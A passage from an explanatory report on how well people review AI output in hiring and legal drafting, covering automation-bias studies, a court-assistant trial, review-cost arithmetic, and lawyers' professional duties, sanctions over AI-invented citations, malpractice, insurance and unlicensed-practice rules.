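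Most of the participants were not recruiters, and the researchers excluded the 15% of tasks in which participants chose the unqualified candidate. More importantly, no single shortlist was wrong. The four remaining candidates were equally good, so using the recommendation to break the tie did not leave the employer with weaker candidates, and the bias became visible only across hundreds of shortlists. A conscientious reviewer seeing one shortlist at a time could miss it too, which is a reason to keep running the audits of selection rates and paired résumés even when a person approves every decision.

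Professionals did not reliably correct bias either. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 HR and banking staff in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some got no AI advice, some got advice from a program that ignored gender and nationality, and some from one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and paid them according to how well an applicant they chose performed.

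Participants were no more likely to follow the fair program than the discriminatory one. Without advice, they favoured women. The fair program removed that preference, while the discriminatory one turned it into a preference for men. But participants often ignored the advice. They chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the program's assessments of the applicants differed greatly, and some of their overrides matched their own preferences. Human review can therefore fail to remove a program's bias and also add the reviewer's.

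The results from Denmark's largest job portal, Jobindex, are more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies for which recruiters could use a list of AI-recommended candidates, search the database themselves, or do both. The system hid names, photos and gender. The researchers calculated the ratio of women's chance of selection to men's, where 1.00 means equal chances.

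| How recruiters found the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, with no review | 0.70 |
| Recruiters' choices from the AI list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters' own searches, without using the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters' own searches after using the list | 0.88 |

Recruiters improved on the AI list, and did best when they also did their own searches. But they chose which vacancies to use the list for, so differences between the jobs may explain part of the pattern. The ratio also doesn't adjust for how well each person suited the vacancy. Kaya works for Jobindex.

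### A trial in which assistance helped

A default judgment is a ruling against a defendant who has not responded to a lawsuit. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so the court's review is often the only check on the creditor's papers. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had a defect that should have prevented judgment, 10% should have ended in a judgment for less money, and 32% needed corrected papers before judgment. Six of the 92 requests for judgment in their sample had a defect serious enough for rejection, but the court rejected none of them.

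The researchers built an assistant on GPT-4.1, now an old model, to check seven legal requirements, such as whether the creditor sued within the four-year time limit. For each requirement, the software finds the relevant pages and the model extracts quotations. The software then discards any quotation it can't find in the file. After this check, the model recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with links to the highlighted passages.

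In a randomised trial, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and the same checklist, and had up to ten minutes per case. One group also had the assistant. On average, its members judged 94% of the requirements correctly, compared with 88% for the others, and spent 26% less time on each. The comparison uses 408 case reviews, 204 per group, which is about half the 792 that 66 students would produce with 12 cases each.

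The trial also gives rare measurements of how many defects reviewers catch.

| Defect | Cases | Caught without the assistant | Caught with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should prevent judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% |
| Should reduce the sum | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| Needs corrected papers | 44 | 86% | 89% |

The percentages are rough because the assistant's benefit is one, six and one additional cases. Fewer false alarms also contributed to the overall gain in accuracy. Students faulted 31% of the cases that needed no corrected papers when they worked without the assistant, and 18% when they used it.

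The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, only a percentage point below the students who used it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore shows that the assistant improved the students' work, but not whether their review made its answers more accurate. The students caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unassisted students avoided. Similarly, *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but did not reliably beat the AI alone. In the LegalBenchmarks.ai study, lawyers who used AI produced fewer reliable drafts than the best tool did by itself.

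### Why some designs helped more than others

The court's assistant made checking much quicker than doing the task from scratch. A student could click on a quotation that gave the date of the last payment, instead of searching 55 pages for it, and compare that date with the filing date. Accuracy rose most on requirements that involved this kind of search. Wilson and colleagues' participants had no comparable shortcut, because they could check the AI's recommendations only against the résumés, which were equally good.

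According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem. A recruiter can look up a quoted line about payroll experience, whereas a fluent paragraph about why a candidate is "a strong fit" gives the recruiter more to agree with. Worledge and colleagues did not test their assistant without the quotations, so it is not known how much the quotations contributed to its benefit.

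An experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, cited by Worledge and colleagues, also supports pointing readers to the source. Among 206 law students working with legal complaints, AI highlighting cut the time taken by 30% with no measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

Summaries of depositions, which are records of sworn testimony before trial, are especially laborious to check. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype that uses a model to turn a transcript into a list of short facts with page and line numbers. The prototype then marks the facts a summary leaves out and the claims that lack support. In the paper's example, a summary mentions a life insurance policy worth $10 million, but the cited passage confirms only the amount, not that the policy is life insurance.

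The design deals with omissions, which highlighted quotations alone do not. But Farzi and colleagues report no test with users, so there is no evidence yet that lawyers catch more errors with it. A model also writes the list of facts, so if it overlooks a key admission in the testimony, the tool will not report that admission as missing from the summary.

### The arithmetic of checking

The best tool in the LegalBenchmarks.ai study produced unreliable drafts 26.7% of the time. If we assume a reviewer catches 70% of those, about 8% of all drafts (0.267 × 0.30) would still go out unreliable.

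Catching more errors helps only if the review doesn't take longer than drafting by hand. Let u be the share of drafts that are unreliable, c the share of those that the reviewer catches, d the minutes needed to draft by hand and r the minutes spent on review. If the reviewer rewrites every bad draft from scratch, the average time is r + ucd. It equals the time for drafting by hand when

r = d(1 − uc).

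The lawyers in the same study took nearly 13 minutes per draft. The table uses that figure, three catch rates measured in the default-judgment trial (61%, 82% and 94%) and two assumed rates. The measured rates come from yes-or-no questions about court papers, so they only illustrate what might happen with contracts.

| Catch rate | Drafts that go out wrong | Break-even review time |
|---|---|---|
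| 50% | 13.4% | 11.3 minutes |
| 61% | 10.4% | 10.9 minutes |
| 70% | 8.0% | 10.6 minutes |
| 82% | 4.8% | 10.2 minutes |
| 94% | 1.6% | 9.7 minutes |

If the reviewer also rewrites 18% of the good drafts by mistake, the break-even time at a 70% catch rate falls from 10.6 minutes to 8.9.

There is less time to save on short documents. If an HR staff member can fill in an offer-letter template in five minutes, a model saves time only if checking the result takes less than about four. Checking may well take longer if they have to trace each term back to the approval record. With legal briefs, a lawyer has to read the cases whether writing the brief by hand or checking a model's, so the model mainly saves time on searching and writing.

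These figures make drafting by hand look better than it is, since 43.3% of the lawyers' own first drafts were unreliable and would also need review. They also don't account for how much harm an error does. Suppose five more minutes per draft would raise the catch rate from 70% to 94%. Over 100 drafts, reviewers would spend 500 more minutes and catch about six more bad drafts, or 78 minutes for each one. The extra time is worthwhile if one of them is the clinics' contract without a data-breach exception, but probably not if the faults are clumsy sentences.

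### Whether a signature improves the work

Some critics argue that human approval mainly gives an organisation somebody to blame. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, cites two well-known versions of this argument. In *Moral crumple zones*, Elish compares the person nearest an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because that person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green argues that people often cannot do the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable.

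One recruiter interviewed by Surati and colleagues said they could "almost blindly" move forward the candidates a bot had approved. The recruiter still felt in control because they were the responsible one, though being responsible had not led them to check more.

One counterargument is that people work more carefully when they will have to answer for the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. A lawyer who signs a brief risks a court penalty and has a legal duty to supervise whoever helped prepare it. That risk and duty did not deter the lawyers in Charlotin's database of AI misuse, but nobody can count the false citations that other lawyers removed because they feared a penalty.

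Both sides can be right, because accountability can make reviewers try harder but does little about the other obstacles. A court attorney with four minutes per file can't read it properly, however much they fear a mistake. The reply is also weaker for hiring. As *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) observes, there is often no agreed correct outcome to compare a decision with, so it is difficult to show that a machine swayed the reviewer. An unfairly rejected bookkeeper may also never learn of the mistake, while a false citation is easy to trace to the lawyer who signed the brief.

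### Juniors who no longer draft

Paralegals and junior lawyers have traditionally learned what good contracts contain by drafting them. If models take over that work, employers may run short of people who can spot a missing exception.

The direct evidence comes mostly from recruiters. Surati and colleagues found the loss of skill most severe among juniors. One with a year's experience worried they could not work without ChatGPT. Another recruiter said they would know far more about the technical jobs they fill if they took a course instead of reading out AI-written questions. A senior recruiter described a team that used an AI-written scoring guide without reviewing it and missed an inappropriate seventh item. These are recollections from a small group of volunteers, and some had gained skills, including one who learned spreadsheet formulas from ChatGPT. *Trusting the Tool* also cites research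 in which fluent AI help left people feeling they understood a subject well, although they had learned the least.

The radiology experiment suggests that experience matters, since the inexperienced readers were much easier to mislead, but it does not show that drafting is the only way to gain experience. In the default-judgment trial, law students new to the task reached 88% accuracy without AI after 80 minutes of training, though they had a checklist written by experts. Such training can probably teach people to find known defects, but deciding what belongs on the checklist seems more likely to require years of practice.

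No published study seems to have followed junior lawyers or paralegals long enough to settle the question. Until one does, a firm can have juniors draft some documents without a model and then compare their drafts with a model's version. This costs little and also shows what the model left out.

### Review designs that have support

*Trusting the Tool* reports that reviewers are less likely to over-rely on a model when they form their own judgment before seeing its output. Surati and colleagues recommend that recruiters explain their reasoning before they see AI content. For the bookkeeping job, the owner would mark which required qualifications the résumé shows before opening the model's checklist. Judging independently may matter more than judging first, since the most balanced selections at Jobindex came from recruiters who saw the recommendations and then searched for themselves. Judging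 every applicant twice takes time, so an employer might do it only for borderline applicants and a random share of the rest.

An organisation can measure its own catch rate by planting errors. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues that human oversight needs testing like any other safeguard, and reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds. If a supervising lawyer plants 20 errors in a month's drafts and the paralegal finds 14, the estimated catch rate is 70%, but with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. If the paralegal also found 28 real errors, there were probably about 40 in total, so about 12 got through. The estimate depends on which errors are planted, so they should include missing clauses as well as wrong figures. The lawyer also has to list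 the planted errors and remove any that remain before a draft goes out.

Planted errors may become more useful as models improve, because they give reviewers a reason to stay alert even if only one draft in fifty has a real fault. Kaya and Bogers describe a study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had high-quality AI, an effect known as "falling asleep at the wheel".

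Rechecking a sample of reviewed work finds errors that the first review missed. In the Los Angeles audit, for example, trained assistants spent about 14 minutes on each case instead of four, and at least three of them judged each case independently. A law firm could have a second lawyer recheck a random selection of approved documents. If 8% of them are faulty, a sample of 36 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty document. In hiring, the sample has to include rejected as well as shortlisted applicants.

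In legal work, highlighting sources has the strongest evidence behind it, from the default-judgment trial and Nielsen and colleagues' experiment. It helps less with omissions, because software can highlight only what it has found. A reviewer who clicks through every highlighted passage in the clinics' contract will confirm the price and dates, and should then search the term sheet for anything without a highlight.

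## Who answers for errors in legal documents

A model has no licence to revoke and cannot pay damages, so when reviewers miss an error, responsibility falls on the people and companies that used or supplied the model. The lawyer who approved the document is usually held responsible first, and may face discipline from the state that issued the licence, a penalty from a judge or a claim for damages from the client. Penalties from judges are the best documented, because judges publish their reasons.

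### Duties that stay with the lawyer

Each American state has its own rules of conduct for lawyers, mostly based on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA). In July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee explained in Formal Opinion 512 how the Model Rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but courts and state bars rely on it.

Rule 1.1 requires competence, so lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their AI tool can and can't do, though they don't have to become experts in AI. The amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, so a brief needs more than a list of ideas for an internal meeting.

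Rule 1.6 requires lawyers to protect clients' information. Some tools learn from what users type, so one client's information could surface in someone else's answer. The committee concluded that a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering confidential information into such a tool, and that a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. The clinics' paralegal can leave out patient names, which the model doesn't need to draft a booking-system contract. But the price and the negotiating position are confidential too, so the firm should still choose a tool whose vendor agrees to keep them private.

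Clients can also expose their own information. 600 Camp's *Two “Must Study” AI Opinions* (2026) reports a New York federal ruling that a client's chatbot queries about a lawsuit were not privileged, so the other side may be able to obtain them. If the clinics' owner asks a chatbot how strong their case is, the software company might later read the answer. Lawyers should warn clients about this at the start.

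Rule 3.3, on candour to courts, forbids lawyers from knowingly making false statements of law or fact. Restrepo and colleagues point out that filing a fake citation without noticing that it is fake is mainly a failure of competence and diligence. It becomes a breach of candour if the lawyer learns that the case may be fake and continues to rely on it.

Rule 1.5 requires lawyers' fees to be reasonable. Suppose a lawyer who charges $400 an hour used to spend five hours on a contract, and now spends 15 minutes instructing a model and 75 minutes reviewing the draft. The lawyer may bill $600 for the time spent, but not $2,000 for the original five hours. A flat fee based on the original five hours may be unreasonable for the same reason. The lawyer also generally can't charge the client for time spent learning to use the tool.

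### What a paralegal may do with a model

Rule 5.3 covers non-lawyers who assist a lawyer. The firm's managers must have measures in place, such as a policy and training, to ensure that assistants' work is consistent with the lawyer's duties. A lawyer who directly supervises a paralegal must make reasonable efforts to ensure the same. That lawyer is also responsible for the paralegal's misconduct if the lawyer ordered or approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the harm and did nothing.

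If the paralegal on the clinics' matter pastes the term sheet into a public chatbot, against a policy that the firm taught and enforced, the supervising lawyer may have broken no rule of conduct. Without such a policy, the lawyer would have a much weaker defence. In either case, the firm would normally have to pay for any harm the paralegal's carelessness caused the clinics, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work.

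The code of ethics of NALA, a paralegal association, allows a paralegal to do any task that a lawyer properly delegates and supervises, provided the lawyer keeps a direct relationship with the client and takes responsibility for the work. A paralegal may not give legal advice, set fees or accept clients, and must protect confidences. The National Federation of Paralegal Associations' similar code also requires paralegals to maintain their competence and disclose their title.

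The clinics' paralegal can therefore instruct the model, compare its draft with the term sheet, look up citations and prepare a redline. But the paralegal can't tell the clinics whether a data-breach exception is worth giving up a discount. Forwarding a model's answer to that question would also be legal advice, even if the paralegal added nothing to it.

Most paralegals have no licence, so a state bar can't discipline them, but they can lose a job or a voluntary certificate. Arizona, Utah and Oregon license some paralegals to advise clients directly on limited matters, and these paralegals answer for their own work. In England anyone can use the title "paralegal". The Solicitors Regulation Authority holds solicitors accountable for the work of the people they supervise, much as Rule 5.3 does.

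### From *Mata* to *Farris*

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that when the other side and the judge questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and supplied copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000 in total. The judge also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

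Courts no longer excuse lawyers for not knowing that AI can invent material, but how a lawyer responds once the errors are found still affects the penalty. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi fined a lawyer $2,500 for a reply brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. The brief challenged a penalty against a colleague at the same firm for suing without proper investigation. According to Chief Judge Elrod (2026) in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, the lawyer first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases". When the court asked about AI, the lawyer admitted using it, but said it was only to organise the arguments and shorten paragraphs. The judges searched the free case databases the lawyer had named and couldn't find the quotations. Legal Newsline notes that the lawyer might have avoided the fine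 by being honest.

The best-documented case involving an assistant is *United States v. Farris*, which the Sixth Circuit decided in April 2026. A lawyer with a 40-year career was representing a man appealing his prison sentence. The lawyer had a staff member upload the trial documents to CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters's legal AI tool, which produced a first draft. The lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours and filed it under the name "CoCounsel Skill Results". That name first made the judges suspicious.

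All the cases in the brief were real, but three quotations were false. The brief also claimed that an earlier decision had reversed a longer sentence given for a defendant's role in a crime, when the decision had upheld that sentence. The court cited Rule 5.3 and held that relying on "staff" to supervise the AI's work fell short of the lawyer's obligations. It did not give the staff member's job title or suggest that they had broken any rule.

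The court gave the lawyer credit for promptly admitting the mistake, but still removed the lawyer from the case, refused payment for the appeal and referred the matter for possible discipline. The client needed a new lawyer and new briefs, which delayed the decision.

In *Garner v. Kadince* (2025), an unlicensed law clerk had used ChatGPT to write a petition. The Utah Court of Appeals ordered the lawyer who signed it to pay the other side's fees, refund the client and give $1,000 to a legal aid group. Restrepo and colleagues mention a Massachusetts lawyer who tried to blame interns for false citations. Pointing to an assistant can explain how an error arose, but it may also be evidence of poor supervision.

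Penalties varied in other 2026 rulings. Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026) reports that in July an appeals court ordered a Florida employee's lawyer to pay fees, and referred the matter for possible discipline, after the lawyer would not explain where two nonexistent decisions had come from. In August, Judge Choe-Groves (2026), sitting in Delaware, gave a remorseful lawyer only a warning. According to Charlotin, a California federal judge declined in January to penalise a lawyer for citing one nonexistent case because it came from Bloomberg Law's research service and the mistake was inadvertent. But lawyers can't count on that excuse, since the *Farris* draft also came from an established legal publisher's product.

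### Whether courts need a special rule for AI

The *Fletcher* court had earlier considered requiring anyone who files a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. It dropped the idea after several commenters argued that existing rules already required accurate filings. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, for example, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law.

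Florida's Supreme Court changed the state's rules in May 2026 so that anyone who signs a filing confirms that the authorities in it exist and are accurately cited, UNC Law Library reports. The rule applies to all citations, so nobody has to decide whether a word processor's suggestions count as AI. The federal court for northern Texas instead requires a disclosure on the first page of any brief prepared with generative AI.

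Florida's certificate adds little to what a lawyer's signature already meant. It may be more useful to people without a lawyer, who might not know they have to look up every case they cite. Nobody seems to have measured whether either kind of rule reduces false citations.

### Several lawyers on one brief

Lawyers often divide the work on a brief. For example, an out-of-state lawyer may write it and a local lawyer may file it because the court requires a locally licensed lawyer. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken the rules of conduct over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but did not fine the local lawyer. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* gives the amount of the other two lawyers' fine as $3,000 and reports that the local lawyer took responsibility for the errors despite receiving the brief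 at the last minute.

An Oregon judge held local counsel partly liable for costs and fees after an out-of-state lawyer in a family dispute over a winery filed a brief with more than 20 fake citations and quotations. According to Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026), the local lawyer has to pay 15% of the $94,704.38 total, or about $14,200, for failing to take a meaningful part in the case.

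The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five lawyers who signed a client's filings had broken Rule 11. It released one from further penalties and punished the other four according to their roles. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that a judge in Pennsylvania ordered one lawyer to pay $4,000 and another to share their firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group.

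Signing without checking is therefore enough for a violation, but the penalty depends on what each lawyer did. Receiving a draft late is a weak excuse, because the local lawyer can refuse to sign or ask the court for more time. Under Rule 11, a firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations, though state courts may differ. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) describes a state judge who fined the lawyer but not the firm.

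A New York judge quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) said fines used to run from about $1,500 to $5,000. The largest sums now come from orders to pay the other side for the time it spent exposing the fake cases. An Illinois firm and one of its partners, for example, had to pay $59,500.

Clients can lose more than their lawyers do. The Oregon judge dismissed the winery case and fined the out-of-state lawyer $15,500. Duane Morris' *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes a lawyer for a group of plaintiffs who was fined only $250 for fabricated case law. But the judge also found the lawyer unfit to represent the group, which delayed its settlement.

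English judges can make a lawyer pay "wasted costs", the expense caused by the lawyer's improper or negligent conduct. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), a barrister and a law centre had to pay £2,000 each over a document that cited five fake cases. The High Court considered that case together with one in which a solicitor had filed a client's research without checking it, and 18 of its 45 citations were to cases that did not exist. The court warned that penalties could go as far as contempt proceedings or a referral to the police, and told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to prevent such errors. The barrister Lee had counted 100 suspected or confirmed British cases by late October 2026 (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

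### What the count of cases can show

Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin's database listed 2,334 decisions on 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

The number of new cases appears to be falling. The database lists 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline, and told Robert that there aren't many cases, all things considered.

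Some of the decline may disappear as more decisions are found. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years. But the database held only 712 at the end of December 2025, so roughly 230 older decisions seem to have been added later. If the third quarter is similarly incomplete, its final count could match the first quarter's. Errors may also be getting harder to spot. Judge Elrod notes that lawyers now more often attribute false quotations to real cases than cite fake cases.

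Charlotin's database can't be used to calculate an error rate. It includes a case only if a court discussed the AI use more than in passing, and in nearly all of them the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, so it misses errors that nobody noticed or that lawyers quietly corrected. The number of filings prepared with AI is also unknown. 800 cases would be 0.8% of 100,000 such filings, but only 0.008% of ten million.

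The same problem affects comparisons between groups of lawyers. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Small firms may well make more of these errors because they have fewer people to check citations, but they also handle a large share of American lawsuits. Without knowing how many filings each group made, nobody can say which has the higher error rate.

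### A malpractice claim over a contract

No judge checks a contract before the parties sign it, so a missing exception can go unnoticed for years, and it matters only if something goes wrong. The sanctions cases are therefore poor evidence of how often models introduce errors into contracts. A client who discovers a defect usually has to sue the lawyer for malpractice.

Suppose the clinics' lawyer approved the model's $60,000 liability cap, which had no exception for data breaches, and a leak then cost the clinics $840,000 more than they could recover from the software company. To recover the $840,000 from their lawyer, the clinics would have to prove four things.

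The clients must prove that the lawyer owed them a duty of care, which is easy because they were the lawyer's clients. The software company could not sue the same lawyer over a clause that hurt it, since a lawyer generally owes no such duty to the other side.

The clinics next have to prove a breach, meaning that a reasonably competent lawyer would have noticed the gap and raised it. They usually need another lawyer to testify about this. It makes little difference whether the clause came from a model, an old template or a junior lawyer. But the model's records can become evidence if, for example, they show that the lawyer approved the draft two minutes after receiving it or ignored the model's warning about the missing exception. Breaking a rule of professional conduct does not prove malpractice by itself, though courts can treat it as evidence of a breach.

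Causation is usually the hardest thing to prove in a contract case. The clinics have to show that a competent lawyer would have got them a better result, which depends on what the software company would have accepted. In *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), the California Supreme Court required clients in such cases to prove that a better outcome was more likely than not.

The last element is the loss the lawyer's mistake caused, which may be much less than $840,000. If the company would never have accepted unlimited liability but might have agreed to a data-breach cap of $300,000, the mistake cost the clinics at most $240,000. If the company could not have paid that much, the loss is even smaller.

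English courts require less proof of what the other side would have done than of what the client would have done. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), solicitors had failed to warn a buyer about a gap in its protection against a company's liabilities. The Court of Appeal held that the buyer had to prove that it would have tried to renegotiate, but only had to show a real chance that the seller would have agreed. Damages then depend on the size of that chance.

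| Chance that the company would have agreed to the $300,000 cap | Damages under the California approach | Damages under the English approach |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0 | $96,000 |
| 60% | $240,000 | $144,000 |
| 90% | $240,000 | $216,000 |

A client can also lose a claim by suing too late. In New York, clients generally have three years from the malpractice to sue, even if they haven't discovered it, although that period is paused while the lawyer still represents them in the same matter. California's outer limit is four years, but it generally does not run until the client has suffered actual harm. If the clinics renewed the contract each year on the same terms and the leak came in the fourth year, a New York client might be too late to sue while a California client still had time.

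### Careful use and refusal

A lawyer who uses a model carefully should be able to meet the standard of care. Courts compare the lawyer's work with that of competent lawyers, who have always relied on forms, assistants and research services. The lawyer's best evidence of care is a record of the term sheet, the instructions, the checks and the changes made during review. Restrepo and colleagues argue that a prudent lawyer now has to know that models fabricate, and that relying on unverified authorities is evidence of breach if it harms the client. So far, no reported malpractice judgment seems to have depended on a model's mistake in a contract.

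It is less clear whether a lawyer could be negligent for refusing to use a model. In 2024, the ABA committee did not require lawyers to use generative AI, but thought it conceivable that they would eventually need it to do some tasks competently. The classic precedent for a stronger duty is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs without working radios to receive weather reports lost their barges in a storm. Few other tugs had working radios at the time, but the court still found these two unfit, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution.

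The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later proposed comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose that having a second model check the clinics' contract costs $100 of a lawyer's time. Assume a 5% chance that the lawyer missed a needed exception, a 65% chance that the model would notice, and a 2% chance of a leak. The check then has a 0.065% chance of preventing a $240,000 loss, which makes it worth $156. It is barely worth doing, since reviewing a few false alarms could use up the $56 difference. The case for checking is much stronger for a contract with ten times as much at stake.

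Courts might not apply Hand's reasoning to lawyers in this way. In malpractice cases they usually ask what competent professionals do, and give less weight to what the profession ought to do. Most American lawyers now use AI for something, but this doesn't show that competent lawyers routinely check every contract with a model. A lawyer who reads the draft carefully without one probably still meets the standard. That could change if such checks become routine and clients can show that the checks reliably find errors lawyers miss.

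Refusing to use AI may reduce a lawyer's fees sooner than it exposes the lawyer to liability. In *Cass v. 1410088 Ontario Inc.* (2018), a Canadian judge reduced a claim for legal costs and remarked that AI would have shortened the lawyer's preparation. Clients who know that a competitor drafts the same contract in an hour can also ask for a lower fee without going to court.

### Vendors' terms and lawyers' insurance

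A lawyer who has to compensate a client may want to recover the money from the model's vendor, but the vendor's terms usually let the lawyer recover little. In its 2025 consumer terms, OpenAI warned users not to treat output as a substitute for professional advice and limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months. A subscriber paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240. Law firms can negotiate their own contracts with vendors, but these may also cap liability at one year's fees, as is common in business software.

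A claim that the model was a defective product might avoid the contract's limits on liability, but American courts have no settled rule on such claims about legal AI tools. Restrepo and colleagues mention *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York court let product-liability claims about a social media algorithm go forward. New European Union rules on defective products, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injury, property damage and lost data, but not purely financial loss, so they will rarely apply to a badly drafted contract.

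Malpractice insurance protects clients as well as lawyers, since a small firm may not have $240,000 to compensate them. Only a few American states require lawyers to carry it. Many policies cover mistakes in "professional services" without mentioning AI, and that would include a lawyer's negligent review of a model's draft. The policies usually exclude fines and court sanctions, so the lawyer in *Fletcher* would probably have had to pay the $2,500 personally.

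Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims from their policies. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion that removes cover for claims arising from any use of AI. It is meant for several kinds of liability policy, including professional liability. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Those policies cover injuries and property damage, so that exclusion matters less to a law firm.

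There seems to be no public count of lawyers' malpractice policies with an AI exclusion, but malpractice insurers are watching the courts. In *Sixth Circuit Signals Zero Tolerance for AI Hallucinations in Appellate Practice*, Lawyers Mutual of Kentucky, the home state of the lawyer in *Farris*, urged all lawyers experimenting with AI to read the decision. A firm should read its exclusions at each renewal and answer any question about AI accurately, because it can lose its cover over a false answer on the application. English solicitors are better protected. Their regulator requires every firm to have insurance and limits what insurers may exclude from the compulsory part, which leaves little room for a general AI exclusion in that part.

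### Unlicensed practice

American states forbid practising law without a licence, but they define legal practice differently. Their definitions usually include advising other people about their legal rights and preparing legal documents for them.

A business can generally prepare its own documents. The furniture maker's owner can use a model to write the bookkeeper's offer letter, and an HR employee at a larger company can do the same. Courts in Michigan and Illinois have allowed lenders' non-lawyer staff to fill in mortgage papers for the lender's own loans, even though the borrower signed them too. But the owner usually can't represent the company in court, because most courts require companies to have a lawyer, except in settings such as small claims.

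The risk is higher for people who do this work for others. An HR consultant who sells model-written non-competes to a dozen employers, and tells each one whether its version is enforceable, is probably practising law in most states. A freelance paralegal who sells contracts to the public without a supervising lawyer probably is too. HR staff should also avoid advising candidates on whether to sign, because they aren't licensed to give legal advice and they work for the employer.

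Vendors faced this problem long before language models. In 1999 a federal court in Texas ruled that selling *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that filled in legal forms, was unlicensed practice of law, and banned its sale. The Texas legislature quickly changed the law to permit such software if it carries a clear notice that it does not replace a lawyer's advice. North Carolina sets stricter conditions for websites that generate legal documents. A lawyer licensed in the state must have reviewed the templates, and the provider may not disclaim liability or limit the customer's damages. The review requirement is hard to apply to a chatbot that writes each clause from scratch, because there are no fixed templates to review.

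It is not settled how these laws apply to general chatbots. In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in Illinois, arguing among other things that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence when it helped a woman try to reopen a dispute she had settled. Consumer law can also restrain vendors. The Federal Trade Commission made DoNotPay pay $193,000 because it had advertised a "robot lawyer" without ever testing whether the product's work matched a lawyer's.

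England restricts legal work much less. Only certain activities, such as conducting litigation and preparing some documents about land, require authorisation under the Legal Services Act 2007. Anyone may draft an ordinary business contract for a customer, with or without a model. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority approved Garfield AI, a law firm that uses a model to help businesses recover small debts. Named solicitors are responsible for the firm's work, and the regulator said the system would not propose case law because the risk of it inventing cases was too high.

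### When the alternative is an old template

Many people who use a model for legal work would not otherwise have hired a lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got too little or no legal help with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. A good lawyer is not a realistic alternative for them, and rules that keep models from giving legal help could leave them with an old form or nothing. According to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, a New York appeals court has acknowledged that generative AI can save money and promote access to justice. Charlotin also told Bloomberg Law that AI has improved access to justice, even though many of the cases in the database come from people without a lawyer.

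Critics reply that people without a lawyer are the least able to notice a mistake, and have nobody to sue if they lose the case because of it. Pfefferkorn counted 160 American cases involving such people by October 2025, compared with 114 involving lawyers, and considers it a scandal that the tools have failed so many of them. A lawyer-approved form may be out of date, but somebody competent has read it at least once, whereas the user is the first person to read a model's draft.

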